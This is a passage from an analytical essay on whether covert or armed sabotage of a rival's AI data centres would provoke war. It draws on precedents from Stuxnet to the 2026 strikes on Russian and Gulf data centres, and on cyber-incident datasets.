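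He worries more broadly that fear of sabotage speeds up arms races. The British navy attacked Copenhagen in 1801 to keep Danish warships from being turned against Britain. By 1807 the Danes had rebuilt, and Britain had to return with more than fifty ships and 25,000 soldiers. A century later, German leaders building their own fleet remembered Copenhagen and expected a similar attack, so they built faster and protected their ports better. A government that had lost a training run to sabotage might likewise order more data centers and guard them more closely.

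### Secrecy, small effects and weakness

Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, and there are three plausible reasons.

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for Iran's restraint, but it covers only the period before the second half of 2010. Until then, Iran could not retaliate because it mistook the attack for bad engineering. Iran still fired no missiles even after its leaders publicly blamed the West that November and Sanger described the American role in detail in June 2012. By refusing to admit anything, the United States and Israel may have made restraint easier, as Carson's account of mutual secrecy would predict.

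The effects were also small. The attack is not known to have killed anyone, Iran could replace the machines, and its leaders could tell the public that the plot had failed.

Finally, Iran had no nuclear weapons and would have fared badly in an open war with the United States. Lindsay (2013) argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that cyber capabilities slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones, and that they are most attractive "when deterrence is intact". On this view, the attackers could risk using malware because their bombers and missiles discouraged Iran from responding with force.

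Iran probably responded in kind. Many experts believe it was behind Shamoon, the malware that hit Saudi Aramco in 2012, and Arquilla considers that attack a logical sequel to Stuxnet. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over a long series of attacks on American banks' websites. In the attacker's calculation, these reprisals fall under *c*, the harms other than war.

Secrecy and small effects could also protect someone who sabotaged an American or Chinese data center from retaliation, but neither country is weak as Iran was. If Iran's weakness prevented war in 2010, we can learn very little from Stuxnet about sabotage between superpowers. One case cannot show whether weakness was the reason, but attacks under other conditions can help.

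### When the attack was impossible to miss

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and Israel publicly took responsibility. Iraq did not retaliate militarily, but it was already fighting a war with Iran and had no border with Israel. Arquilla credits the raid with delaying Saddam Hussein's plans enough that he had no bomb in the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid instead pushed Iraq into a secret and much more determined weapons program.

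In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert, apparently with North Korean help. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Syria complained that Israeli planes had entered its airspace, but denied that the building was a reactor and cleared away the ruins. It did not retaliate, even though it knew what Israel had done and had lost the whole project. Public silence about the reactor made it easier for Syria to hold back, but so did Israel's clear military superiority.

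Natanz itself allows a better comparison, because the attackers hit it again in April 2021, when a sudden blackout cut both its main and backup power. Zetter, in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, explains that centrifuges have to slow down gradually and an abrupt stop can shake them to pieces. Iran blamed Israel. Within days it began enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before, but it did not start a war.

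In June 2025 Israel attacked openly, bombing Natanz and other nuclear sites along with air defenses, military commanders and scientists. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. On 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including Natanz, and the next day Iran launched missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving advance warning. A ceasefire on 24 June ended that round of fighting but not the conflict.

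Iran fought back in 2025 even though it was no stronger than in 2010. Its allies in Lebanon and Syria had suffered heavy defeats, and Israel had damaged its air defenses the year before. Weakness alone therefore can't explain why Iran didn't fight over Stuxnet, so the secrecy and limited effects of that attack must have mattered. The comparison isn't perfect, because in 2025 Iran was responding to the killing of its generals as well as to the loss of equipment. Even then, Iran seems to have feared a bigger war, since it warned the Americans before firing at their base.

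### The attack on China that never came

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear program before China had a bomb, a precedent that *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions when discussing preventive action. Kennedy worried that a nuclear China would be reckless. In 1963 he had an envoy, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping the program, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and discussed with Taiwan whether to send in sabotage teams.

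Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He thought a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power much less than people feared, and that bombing the known sites would only delay it. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one a month later.

The Americans rejected the attack even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. They expected the attack to gain little (a low *s*), thought the danger was tolerable (a low *L*), and did not want a war with a country of China's size. This supports the view that governments are reluctant to openly attack a major power. But leaders who believed that superintelligence would decide their country's survival would not share Robert Johnson's relaxed view of the stakes.

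### North Korea already had the bomb

North Korea is the most useful precedent, because the reported sabotage came after its first nuclear test in 2006. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea's nuclear program at about the time of the attack on Natanz. The attempt failed because the country's isolation kept the Americans from reaching the key machines.

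In March 2017 Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korean missile tests. The Musudan, a missile meant to reach the American island of Guam, failed in seven of its eight tests in 2016. Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the United States was responsible.

Nobody has shown publicly how many of these failures the United States caused. Several missile experts doubted that it caused any, since North Korea was rushing an engine it had barely tested, and new rockets often explode. Whatever the cause, the delay was short. North Korea gave up on the Musudan, switched to a different engine, and in 2017 successfully tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland.

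North Korea did not attack the United States or South Korea over the failed tests, even though its leader apparently suspected sabotage. This is the best historical evidence that a government can covertly interfere with a nuclear power's most prized program without starting a war. The evidence is modest, though, because it rests on press reports, the damage may have been slight, and North Korea may never have found proof. North Korea was also far weaker than the United States in conventional forces, so even a limited strike would have risked its own destruction. The United States or China would have more options for responding to sabotage.

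Setting the cases side by side makes a gap visible.

| Target | Did the victim have nuclear weapons? | Openness | Damage | Victim's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | No | Announced | Reactor destroyed | No military response |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Known to both, not admitted | Reactor destroyed | No military response |
| Natanz, about 2007–2010 | No | Hidden until 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Probably cyberattacks |
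| North Korean missiles, 2014–2017 | Yes | Suspected | Uncertain, soon overcome | New missile designs |
| Natanz, 2021 | No | Suspected at once | Centrifuges destroyed, number uncertain | Higher enrichment |
| Iran, June 2025 | No | Open | Severe, at several sites | Missile attacks |

None of these cases combines a nuclear-armed victim with severe damage. Sabotage that stopped an American or Chinese superintelligence project would do exactly that.

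Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) warn in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that cyber operations against nuclear weapons or their command systems can make war more likely during a crisis, a danger that the quiet outcome in North Korea could hide. Rendall and colleagues' point about hacked systems applies here, since a state that does not know its missiles are disabled may overrate its chances. The attacker cannot correct this mistake without giving its rival a chance to repair the missiles, so each side expects the other to back down. The same could happen if a government had hidden access to a data center that its rival's armed forces relied on.

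### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a security researcher in Zurich, thinks sabotage is usually not very damaging while it remains secret. He treats hacking as a form of subversion, like placing a spy in a factory. The attacker takes a system that somebody else designed and turns it against its owner. To do so, the attacker has to find a weakness in the system, exploit it without being noticed, gain control, and keep control until the damage is done.

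All of this limits three things that an attacker wants:

1. Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect.
2. Intensity combines how badly the operation hurts each target with how many targets it hits.
3. Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over the effects, including whether they spread to others.

Maschmeyer's "subversive trilemma" holds that improving an operation's speed, damage or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who rushes has less time to study the system and makes more mistakes. An attacker who wants more damage needs deeper or wider access, which raises the risk of discovery. An attacker who wants precision has to prepare for longer and limit the number of targets. Stuxnet combined serious physical damage with careful control, but it took about five years to develop and still eventually spread beyond its target.

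Maschmeyer tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine, where he expected unusually good conditions for hackers. Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and much of the industrial equipment was Russian. Hackers prepared for 19 months before cutting power to part of Ukraine in 2015, and operators restored it within six hours. The next attack on the grid took 31 months to prepare and was meant to do more severe damage, but it only partly worked and caused a 75-minute outage. NotPetya, in 2017, took six months and hit far more computers than the other operations, but it also spread around the world and disrupted companies in Russia. Maschmeyer rated the strategic value of the election and power grid operations as negligible.

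Five operations by one country are a narrow test, and Maschmeyer chose them from a conflict in which Russia was also using other means. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors when he concludes that cyber operations are of limited use. The trade-offs between speed, intensity and control also hold only if everything else stays equal. Better tools, such as AI that finds weaknesses quickly, could improve all three together, although defenders can use such AI too. The trilemma is best read as a strong tendency that exceptional skill or luck can overcome, as Maschmeyer allows in what he calls "unicorn" scenarios.

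### Sabotage strong enough to stop an AI project

An attacker that wanted to stop a superintelligence project might need all three qualities at once. It would need intensity, because the developer may have several data centers, saved copies of its models and staff who know how to start again. Destroying a tenth of the machines, as Stuxnet apparently did, would not be enough. The attacker would also need control, because damage that spread to hospitals or military networks could provoke the armed response it hoped to avoid. And it might need speed, if its leaders became convinced of the danger only when the rival was close to success.

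An attacker could give up speed and start years ahead. But Natanz ran the same basic centrifuge for years, whereas AI developers change their chips and software often, so the attacker's knowledge would go out of date. Power and cooling equipment changes more slowly, but its failures are easier to notice. If the attacker instead gave up control, it might do enough damage in time, but the victim would probably see what was happening, and the risk of war, *e*, would rise. If it gave up intensity, the disruption would be brief and fairly safe but would hardly affect the race.

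The attacker might try to combine many small disruptions. Suppose each one delays the project by a month and has a 10% chance of being discovered. A year's delay would take 12 disruptions, and the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.9^12, or about 28%. The first discovery would probably also lead the developer to search for the others. So the campaign as a whole may cross the threshold even if each disruption stays well below it.

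Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, concludes that cyber operations tend to become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This is awkward for MAIM, which depends on sabotage working best when a rival is about to gain lasting dominance.

However, the attacker may only need to delay the project. A country six months behind could benefit greatly from a six-month delay, even if its rival then recovered completely. Stuxnet's defenders judge it by the delay it caused, which may have kept Iran from a bomb until negotiations could begin. The precedents suggest that a modest delay is much easier to achieve than permanent failure, and covert sabotage is most likely to stay below the threshold of war when the attacker wants only delay.

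### Operations missing from the record

There are very few such cases, and Stuxnet dominates what people believe about them. Aanonsen (2025), in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, argues that this one exceptional operation still shapes how people understand the role of cyber operations in conflict. Lindsay, who has revised his approach, proposed in a talk at the Hertie School in Berlin treating Stuxnet as part of about two decades of discreet campaigns. Most studies had treated it as a single act of cyber warfare. If he is right, Iran was responding to a long contest that also included the killing of its scientists, and it is hard to match its responses to particular attacks.

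The best-hidden operations are missing from the public record altogether. In April 2026 the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, sabotage malware that dates to 2005 (Paganini 2026, *Fast16*). It spread by itself and quietly altered the results of software for high-precision calculations. *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier 2026) says that it was almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and that it was deployed against Iran years before Stuxnet. Fast16 resembles the covert sabotage of a training run more closely than Stuxnet does, because the computers keep working but give wrong answers. Outsiders took about two decades to recognize it, and there is still no public account of what damage it did or whether Iran noticed.

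Missing cases distort the record in two directions. If one of ten known operations led to fighting, and another 40 stayed secret and led to none, the true rate would be one in 50, and covert sabotage would be safer than it looks. But governments also choose which operations to attempt, and they probably reject those that seem most likely to start a war, as the Americans did with China in 1964. A low rate of war among the operations they chose would then be weak evidence about the ones they rejected, and sabotage meant to end a nuclear power's most important project could easily be among them.

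## Armed attacks on nuclear powers and on data centers

In October 2026 Ukraine bombed AI infrastructure in Russia, a nuclear power. Its drones struck three data centers of the internet company Yandex, including the two that housed all of Yandex's supercomputers. They later hit sites belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and the social media company VK. Russia kept bombing Ukrainian data centers with conventional weapons, as it had since September, and did not use nuclear weapons.

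The claim that nobody would dare attack a nuclear power's data centers is therefore not always true. It may still hold for China and the United States, which are not at war with each other.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

Russia began this round on 23 September, when it damaged a data center in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. Two days later a drone hit the Kyiv offices of the telecoms company Datagroup and killed four people, according to the Guardian, as cited in the Hungarian site 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026). Russia, which called its campaign a "forced digital detox", said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Datagroup site. Ukraine's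 foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that civilians rely on such networks for warnings of incoming missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

Ukraine responded about two weeks after the Kyiv strike. The dates below come from *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

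| Date | Place | Owner | What the owner said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Serious damage, site stopped |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of service |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Site stopped |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Attack confirmed, services normal |
| 18 October | Leningrad region | VK | Attack confirmed, services running |

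The Sberbank site was still under construction. Other counts are slightly higher. *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, says Ukraine hit six of these three companies' 12 large data centers, though it names only five regions. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* adds a facility linked to the Federal Tax Service.

### Had data centers been off limits?

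A pro-war Russian blogger who writes as "Art Jockey" claimed that Russia and Ukraine had both treated data centers as an informal red line. The blogger said Putin decided to cross it first, which freed Ukraine to do the same. The Kyiv Independent reported this, but a blogger's claim is weak evidence of a tacit agreement between two governments.

Earlier events in the war also count against it. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) notes that, according to Microsoft, Ukrainian government data centers were among the first targets of Russian cruise missiles in 2022. In April 2024, hackers tied to Ukraine's security service reportedly took down a Russian data center and destroyed 300 terabytes of data. War on the Rocks describes that attack as a response to Russian attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure. According to 444, The Guardian judged that Russia had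 hit Ukrainian data centers before, but never on this scale.

Still, neither Russia nor Ukraine seems to have run a sustained bombing campaign against the other's commercial data centers in more than four years of war. They may have been observing a rule, or they may have preferred to use their missiles on other targets. Discussing Ukraine's strikes on online retailers' warehouses, Putin said that Russia probably should have expected such attacks but "thought those things wouldn't occur to them". He seems to have underestimated Ukraine rather than relied on a shared rule.

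If there was a rule, it did not last long. Each government described its own strikes as retaliation. Zelensky said that Ukraine was responding to attacks on its data centers, while Putin counted Ukrainian strikes on energy facilities among the causes of the exchange. An unwritten understanding between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if each side thought the other had broken it first.

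### How much damage the strikes did

Yandex admitted that two sites had stopped working and that it had lost part of a third, but it said little about the equipment inside. On 12 October, UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reported that the number of broken servers and the repair time were still unknown.

The most serious claim, reported by the science publication T-invariant, is that the three supercomputers Yandex used to develop AI models have shut down indefinitely. Two were in Sasovo and the third was in Vladimir. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, which summarizes the investigation, cleaning soot from the servers could take half a year, and replacing the damaged A100 chips, made by the American company Nvidia, could take years because of sanctions. No independent inspection has confirmed these reports, and Ukrainian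 outlets have a reason to prefer the most damaging account.

A month later, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that the facilities hit in October had made up roughly 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and that most services were running again. Full repairs could take up to six months, according to the newspaper Kommersant. Yandex said it had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the other 3%.

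These accounts may be compatible. A cloud company can move a payment service to servers in another city, but Yandex had no fourth supercomputer to take over a large training run. Banking and taxi apps could therefore have been working again while AI research was still stopped.

Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, expects Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers to set back Russian AI significantly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that they will have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. Both forecasts can be right, because a significant setback for Russia may matter little to a race in which it is already behind.

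Russia's digital infrastructure was unusually easy to cripple. A former head of Yandex Ukraine estimated that about 80% of Russia's data centers were in or around Moscow, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Russian law also requires companies to keep their data in Russia, whereas Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied countries. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but not three in four days. Bendett thinks that Russia would have to strike a hundred Ukrainian sites continuously to be effective. The share of the threatened loss that an attack averts (*s* in the attacker's calculation) thus depends heavily on how widely the victim has spread its machines.

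### How Russia responded

On 10 October, two days after the first strike on Yandex, Russia hit data centers in Odesa and Kyiv. On 13 October the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, acknowledged that Yandex was having difficulties and called the company "strong and powerful", according to CNA's *Kremlin says the government is discussing Yandex's problems after Ukrainian strikes*. Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity the next day and did not mention the strikes during the public part of the meeting.

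Putin first spoke about attacks on data centers on 15 October, when he told a business association, "They started it. They shouldn't have started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) took this as confirmation that Russia was retaliating for damage to its own data centers. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) said it was unclear whether he meant the Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank or Russia's own attacks on Ukrainian data centers. He did not threaten to use nuclear weapons in either reading.

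According to Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), the Russian military reported striking five Ukrainian data centers in October, one of them twice. The military had claimed at least as many in September, before Ukraine attacked Yandex. These claims come from one side and don't indicate how heavy each strike was, but they show no sudden jump in the campaign after Russia's own data centers burned.

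The attacks continued into the winter. On the night of 2 December, Russian drones struck a data center in Dnipro. Russia's Defense Ministry said the center had given Ukrainian forces internet access for processing intelligence and satellite images, according to the Russian technology site CNews in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). The extent of the damage was unknown.

At home, the Russian government worked on protecting data centers. Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity for possible government use, and one regional governor suggested moving servers into disused open-pit mines. Russian companies started looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan.

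Ukraine also took a risk with other targets. On 9 October, the day of the Kaluga strike, its General Staff announced attacks on a research institute for missile launch complexes and a center for eliminating intercontinental ballistic missiles, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Moscow evidently did not treat these attacks as an attempt to disable its nuclear forces, the situation its doctrine describes most clearly.

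### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, early in Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. This was the first attack on an American company's data centers. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, though Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih*, in Slovenian, notes that Iran may not have aimed at it. Fire, power failures and water from the sprinklers caused much of the damage. Banking and ride-hailing services broke down in parts of the region.

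In September Amazon stopped trying to restore data that customers had stored only at two of the three sites. By then most customers had recovered in other regions, using backups or copying data that was still accessible. So even with the buildings out of action, the lasting loss fell mainly on customers who had kept all their data in one place.

Data centers in Iran were also targets. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on 11 March hit a data center in Tehran that was linked to Bank Sepah and contained salary data.

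Iran kept threatening data centers after it had attacked them. It named Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi, as a possible target. In October its security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. By then the UAE was reportedly reviewing its plans for the campus, which was originally meant to cover ten square miles. The attacks had therefore probably affected plans for future AI infrastructure, without further losses for Iran.

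CEOBS cites a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks on data centers by 17 October 2026, and more followed. Most of the well-documented attacks were part of the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, so the total is very weak evidence of how often states attack data centers in peacetime.

Iran's strikes on an American company's data centers in the Gulf did not test whether the United States, a nuclear power, would go to war over such an attack. American aircraft were already bombing Iran, so Washington never had to decide whether the loss of a data center justified a war. The sites were also outside American territory, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes do show that American military power did not protect the data centers once Iran was under attack and had less to lose.

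### Three earlier attacks on nuclear powers

Data centers are a new target, but states have attacked nuclear powers before. Three cases are especially useful because the target was sensitive, the fighting was recent, or the victim seriously considered nuclear weapons.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones launched from inside Russia to attack several air bases that housed strategic bombers. These aircraft can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and around ten of those were destroyed.

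This attack was much more dangerous than one on a data center would be, since it damaged part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators still met in Istanbul the next day. Putin told Donald Trump by telephone that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and over 40 missiles at Ukraine, but it had carried out similar raids before. Russia had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate because it still had its submarines and land-based missiles, and an attack on those might have drawn a different response.

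India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and their fighting in May 2025 escalated faster. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist bases. The two air forces fought that night, and the exchange of drones and missiles grew over the next three days. On 10 May, India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters of the organization that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

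Pakistan struck Indian bases in return. Its military also said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defense minister then said that no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began the same day. The two governments had fought for four days below the nuclear threshold, as one would expect from the stability-instability paradox. But the danger grew with each round, and it is hard to know what would have happened if the fighting had continued.

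In a more alarming case, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on 2 March 1969 on a disputed island in the Ussuri River (Zhenbao in Chinese, Damansky in Russian) and killed about 30 of them. The Soviet Union fought back two weeks later with artillery and rockets. China had tested its first atomic bomb only five years before, and its arsenal was tiny compared with the Soviet one.

Many historians believe that Mao meant to discourage Soviet pressure on the border with a single sharp attack. If so, the pressure grew for months instead. Clashes spread to Xinjiang, thousands of kilometers to the west. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, but Chinese leaders still feared a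 surprise attack. In October they left the capital and put their forces on alert. Border talks began that month.

A skirmish over a nearly worthless island led one nuclear power to discuss a preventive attack on another. Neither side used a nuclear weapon, but the country that started the skirmish had badly misjudged how the other would see a limited operation. Someone planning to destroy a single data center could make the same mistake, and the data center would be far more valuable than the island.

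### What carries over to an attack in peacetime

In all these cases the nuclear-armed victim fought back without using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union counterattacked, Pakistan fired missiles, and Russia bombed Ukraine. Iraq and Syria did not respond militarily to the earlier raids, but they had no nuclear weapons and were in a poor position to fight, whereas the United States and China are in a very good position to do so.

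That affects *e*, the chance of major war that an attack adds. The earlier illustration, which put *e* at 4%, used a 40% chance that the victim would respond with limited force. That looks much too low for a missile or drone attack on the American or Chinese mainland. If the chance were 90%, and the chance of further escalation stayed at 10%, *e* would be 9%. That would deter a mildly worried government, whose ceiling is 3.6%, but not a frightened one, whose ceiling is 14.4%.

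The war in Ukraine cannot provide better numbers, because Ukraine and Russia had already been fighting for more than four years when Ukraine hit Yandex. Kyiv had to consider only whether Russia would respond with something worse than it was already doing. A Chinese leader who ordered a peacetime attack on a data center in Virginia would be starting a fight with the United States, and so would risk far more.

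Russia also had few ways to punish Ukraine further without using nuclear weapons, because it was already bombing power stations, warehouses and ports. In peacetime, the United States could answer a Chinese attack with sanctions, cyber operations or a strike on a comparable Chinese site, and each would be a large change in how it treated China. Having these options might help a president respond moderately, but it would also give both countries more chances to misjudge each other.

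Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. It makes Russia's restraint more impressive, because Ukraine could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. But Russia could have expected the United States and other countries to react severely to a nuclear strike. It also had less reason to fear that Ukraine's attacks were the start of a nuclear war than the United States would have if Chinese missiles were approaching.

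The stakes were also much lower than in the race to superintelligence that worries strategists. Yandex's supercomputers ran on chips that Nvidia had introduced in 2020, and Russia's leaders had no prospect of reaching superintelligence first. Losing these machines hurt the economy and embarrassed the government. No armed attack on a data center so far has shown how a government would respond if it believed the attack had made it lose that race.

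Two small incidents in NATO countries happened in conditions somewhat closer to peacetime. In September someone set fire to a Starlink satellite internet station in central Poland that served Ukraine, and local officials suspected Russian sabotage. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data center in Vilnius, which Lithuanian accounts also linked to Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists in Vilnius were more likely targeting Starlink equipment than the data center itself. Neither incident led to fighting between NATO and Russia. The attackers did little damage and Russia's role was open to doubt, so these incidents are closer to covert sabotage than the strikes on Yandex are.

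After the Yandex strikes, the historian Phillips O'Brien predicted in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centers would almost certainly also become targets in conflicts short of war, as governments learn how much depends on them. This is one historian's forecast, but other governments have been able to see both the disruption in Russia and Moscow's limited response.

The absence of nuclear war in four episodes (the 1969 Sino-Soviet border clashes, the fighting between India and Pakistan, the attack on Russia's bombers and the strikes on its data centers) is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each episode had carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear war, all four would still have ended without one about 66% of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66). With a 1% chance in each, the figure would be about 96%. A reader who initially thought the two risk levels equally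 likely would therefore raise the probability of the 1% level only from 50% to about 59% after all four episodes ended without nuclear war.

What leaders say and do during a crisis can be more informative than how it ends. In 1969 Soviet officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites, and Chinese leaders fled their capital. Nothing comparable is publicly known about the Kremlin in October 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But historians learned much of what they know about 1969 only decades later, when archives opened and participants began to talk.

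## Cyber incident records, survey experiments and war games

Armed attacks on nuclear powers are rare, but states often break into each other's computers, so there is much more evidence about hacking. Researchers have collected records of real intrusions, asked the public how their government should respond to hypothetical ones, and had players run a government in a simulated crisis. The records show what real governments did, but they include hardly any severe attacks. Surveys and games can include attacks of any severity, but participants do not have to live with the consequences.

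For a long time, specialists had little evidence about cyber operations. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explains that scholars mostly theorized about them, as they do about nuclear war. She considers common beliefs about when such operations cause instability "intuitive at best, and misguided at worst".

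### Records of 433 incidents

In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) complain that exaggerated claims based on a few cases dominate research on cyber conflict. They and their colleagues have therefore built a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states. Version 2.0 contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, according to the team's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, published by the Modern War Institute. An incident is one government's operation against another and may include many separate attacks. The team excludes attacks by criminals and independent hackers. It gathers a news article and a technical report for each incident, then checks whether different people classify the incident the same way.

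*Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) classifies 61% of its incidents as espionage and another 28% as simple disruption, such as knocking a website offline. Only 10.7%, or about 46 incidents, are classified as degradation, the more serious attacks that damage a system or its data. The team rates severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly causes mass death. It gives 115 incidents a 4, a few a 5 or 6, and none a higher score. The paper concludes that people tend to exaggerate how much states use cyber operations.

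No incident in the dataset is known to have started a war, though some of the rivals, such as Russia and Georgia in 2008, were already fighting. If each of the 46 degradation attacks had carried an independent 14.4% chance of war, the most that the frightened government in the earlier illustration would accept, the chance of all 46 passing without a war would have been less than one in a thousand. The average risk from these attacks was therefore almost certainly too low to deter that government. But the record doesn't rule out an average risk high enough to deter the mildly worried government, whose limit was 3.6%. At that risk per attack, all 46 would pass without a war about 19% of the time.

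The record is much weaker evidence about severe attacks. If ten incidents had a severity of 5 or 6, and each carried a 14.4% chance of war, there would still be about a 21% chance that none led to war. Sabotage that stopped a national AI project might also be more provocative than any of them.

Victims in the dataset made concessions in 2.8% of incidents, or about 12. In the previous version, which had 266 incidents, the share was 4.5%, also about 12, so the added incidents seem to have produced almost no concessions. MAIM depends on a developer giving up a project because it expects sabotage, but governments have very rarely made concessions after the cyber operations on record.

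Like the record of sabotage, the dataset leaves out operations that stayed secret. U.S. Army Cyber Command and other American agencies also helped with the project, and the researchers say they cannot fully remove the resulting bias.

In 2022 Iranian hackers damaged Albanian government systems because Albania was hosting an Iranian opposition group. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking the alliance's mutual defense clause, according to the Modern War Institute, but expelled Iran's diplomats instead.

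### Why cyber operations have rarely escalated

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to the nature of cyber operations. A government that wants to retaliate quickly often lacks suitable access to its enemy's systems, because gaining it takes months or years. The effects are usually limited and temporary, so the victim has little reason to respond with missiles. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down. A government that uses its access for sabotage also usually loses it for spying, so it may prefer to keep spying.

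Sabotage of AI infrastructure would only partly fit this account. The victim would still need access to the attacker's systems to retaliate in kind, though the United States and China probably already have some. The value of spying would also discourage an attack early in the race, but it would matter less if the attacker thought it was about to lose the race permanently.

The Lonergans' explanation relies partly on cyber operations having limited effects, and that part is the most likely to fail for AI sabotage. An attack that only delayed one training run would resemble the operations they studied, but their theory gives no reason to expect restraint after an attack that ended the project.

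The Lonergans themselves make an exception for operations that might affect nuclear weapons, especially their command and communications. An intrusion there could cause the kind of unintended escalation Acton describes.

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations tend to calm relations between states in peacetime, when they act as a pressure valve by giving leaders a nonlethal option that looks less threatening than a bombing raid. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities offer more opportunities for provocation and can make matters worse. Most recorded cyber incidents happened during periods of relative peace between the major powers, so the record may show only the calming effect.

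A literature review in War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes features that dampen escalation from features that amplify it. According to the review, skeptics have accurately explained why cyber conflict has not yet led to conventional war. But that explanation applies to future conflicts only if the conditions stay the same. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise describes cyber conflict as escalating inside cyberspace "but not yet out of it".

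Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected, and identifies three characteristics that have limited them to tactical uses. He expects AI to alter all three, though not equally. If AI lets hackers prepare faster and do more damage, victims will have more reason to be angry, and incidents up to 2020 will be a poorer guide to how victims respond.

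### Volt Typhoon: access without damage

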